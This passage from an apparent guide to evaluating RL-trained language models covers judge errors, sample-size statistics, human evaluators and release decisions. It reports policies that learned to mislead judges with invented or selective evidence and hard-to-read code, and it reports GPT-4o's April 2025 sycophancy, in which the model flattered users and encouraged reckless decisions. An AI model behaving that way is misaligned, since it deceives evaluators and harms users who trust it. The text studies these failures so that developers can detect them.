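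A trained policy and its starting model can differ in the same way, because training moves the policy towards answers that the judge overrates. This can also affect judges that were not used in training. When Zhou had other models grade the self-trained policy's answers, $\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$ fell from 0.27 to 0.08 for a Llama judge and from 0.21 to 0.05 for a Gemma judge. The developer should therefore label answers from both the trained policy and its starting model, even when the evaluator comes from another model family.

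For questions with a definite answer, improving the evaluator may be easier than correcting for its errors. Zhou's judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when prompted to solve the problem itself and compare. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review. This method works only if the judge can solve most of the problems, and it can't be used to grade a counselling reply, which has no definite answer.

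### How many questions the test needs

If a policy answers 61% of 200 questions correctly, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.61 \times 0.39/200} \approx 0.035$. The 95% interval is then about 7 points either side, which is wider than most gains from a training run. To find out how many questions a comparison needs, let $V$ be the variance of the difference for one question and $\delta$ the smallest gain the test should detect. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the gain, the number is

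$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, V}{\delta^2}$$

Near 60% accuracy, each model's score on a question has a variance of $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. If each model answers a different set of questions, $V$ is 0.48, and detecting a gain of 3 points takes about 4,200 questions per model.

Pairing reduces this number. If both models answer the same questions, some are easy for both and some hard for both, and this shared difficulty cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other. With a correlation $\rho$ between the two models' scores, the variance of the difference falls to

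$$V = 0.48\,(1-\rho)$$

About 2,100 questions are enough at a correlation of 0.5, and about 840 at 0.8. A trained policy and its starting model probably agree on more questions than two unrelated models would, so pairing should help more than usual. In Miller's example with graded scores, the difference has a variance of 1/9, and detecting a gap of 3 points takes 969 questions.

For pass-or-fail scores, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that exactly one model got right. Suppose that on 1,000 questions the starting model gets 600 right and the trained policy 630. The policy alone is right on 130 questions and the starting model alone on 100. The test statistic is

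$$\frac{130-100}{\sqrt{130+100}} \approx 1.98$$

This is just above the usual threshold of 1.96. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would give about 1.38, which is not significant.

Sampling several answers per question also helps when random sampling causes much of the noise. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. The developer should average the scores for each question first, because ten answers to one question are not ten independent observations. Scores for several questions about one text, or for several rubric criteria applied to one answer, are not independent either. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this dependence tripled the standard error.

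When many checkpoints or benchmarks are tested, some will show a gain by luck. *evalci* (2026) reanalyses a public ranking of models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Choosing one main measure before testing avoids most of this problem.

Testing on more questions makes the comparison between two checkpoints more precise, but it can't establish whether the training method works reliably. In Wang's two correct-label runs with the smaller policy, accuracy fell by 0.8 points in one and rose by 5.2 in the other. A developer who only wants to release a checkpoint can accept this variation between runs, but one who wants to conclude that a new judge or reward is better needs several runs with both the new version and the old one.

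### Errors by human readers

Reading a model's answers can reveal faults that no one thought to measure, but people make mistakes that training can exploit. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on questions about long stories and on programming problems. They then asked people to judge 250 answers from each model, without telling them whether an answer came from before or after training. The judges had three minutes for each story question and ten minutes for each program, which they could run.

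After training, the readers approved 6 to 9 percentage points more of the story answers and 14 points more of the programs, but correctness barely changed. On story questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the readers' false-positive rate rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented or selective evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read.

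Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later criticised the training set-up in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model never saw the story. The policy could therefore learn only to sound right. When they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in the one setting they tested. Wen and colleagues replied that missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check everything either.

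In the human study, people with little time accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. That main measurement still stands because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study, but the study no longer supports the claim that ordinary training has this effect. Later experiments, including Zhou's and Wang's, did find policies that became more convincing without becoming more correct, but they used models as judges, not people.

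A developer can measure readers' errors the same way as a judge's, by including answers whose correctness is already known and computing the false-positive rate for each model. Readers also need the source material and enough time to use it. If training has given the policy a recognisable style, readers may identify its answers even when the model's name is hidden, so it is worth asking them afterwards to guess which model wrote each answer.

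The sample size limits what readers can conclude. If they find no serious fault in 100 random answers, up to about 3% of all answers could still have one. If they compare 200 pairs and prefer the trained policy's answer in 58%, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 51% to 65%.

#### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

Readers' doubts about a model are useful only if they can change the decision. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because it had become sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had tested the update.

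OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no evaluation that measured it. The company released the update based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was not independent of the training, because the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial's measures included the same kind of rating. If users tend to reward agreement, such ratings would make the model more agreeable in training and then raise its score in the trial. OpenAI thinks that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had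 focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI describes the training only as reinforcement learning from several reward signals and does not attribute the problem to GRPO.

OpenAI now says it will block a release over a behaviour problem even when the evidence is only qualitative and the metrics look good. It does not report how often testers had doubts about updates that turned out well, so it is hard to estimate how many good updates this policy would block. A less drastic rule would delay the release until someone has measured the suspected problem. In this case, the testers could have written prompts in which a user states something false or plans something reckless, then counted how often each model went along with it.

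### Accepting, retraining or rejecting

Suppose the smallest gain worth having is 3 points. The developer can accept the policy if the whole confidence interval for the gain lies above 3, no other important quality has fallen too far, and the readers have no unresolved doubts. If the whole interval lies below 3, the policy has failed. If the interval includes 3, the test is inconclusive. In the McNemar example, the interval runs from about 0 to 6 points, so the gain is statistically significant but may be too small to matter. Showing that a true gain of 6 points exceeds 3 takes about as many questions as showing that a true gain of 3 exceeds 0.

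Qualities that must not get worse need their own test, because the lack of a statistically significant drop doesn't show that there was no drop. If each model answers 200 questions with accuracy near 60%, an unpaired comparison would detect a real loss of 5 points only about one time in six. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence bounds fixed in advance to test whether a quality has held steady. If the developer can tolerate a loss of 2 points, the lower end of the confidence interval for the change has to be above −2.

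When a policy fails, the rest of the evidence suggests what to do next.

| Training judge's score | Independent evaluator | Other evidence | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rose | No gain, or a loss | The control improved | Change the judge or the reward, then retrain |
| Rose | No gain, or a loss | The control did not improve either | Check the data and training settings before blaming the judge |
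| Rose | Gain | Readers found a serious fault | Measure the fault, and reject the policy if the fault is common |
| Rose | Gain too small to be sure | Readers found no fault | Test on more prompts, if the written rule allows it |
| Flat | No gain | None needed | Keep the starting model and look for ties or a weak training signal |

Adding prompts until the result becomes significant would raise the risk of a false alarm, so the written rule should specify how many prompts the developer may add and how the analysis will account for analyzing the results a second time.

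If a developer reads the failures from a failed test, changes the judge and tests the next policy on the same prompts, the choice of judge will partly reflect those prompts, so they are no longer a fresh test. A developer who expects to retrain should set aside enough prompts for several final tests and use a new set each time.
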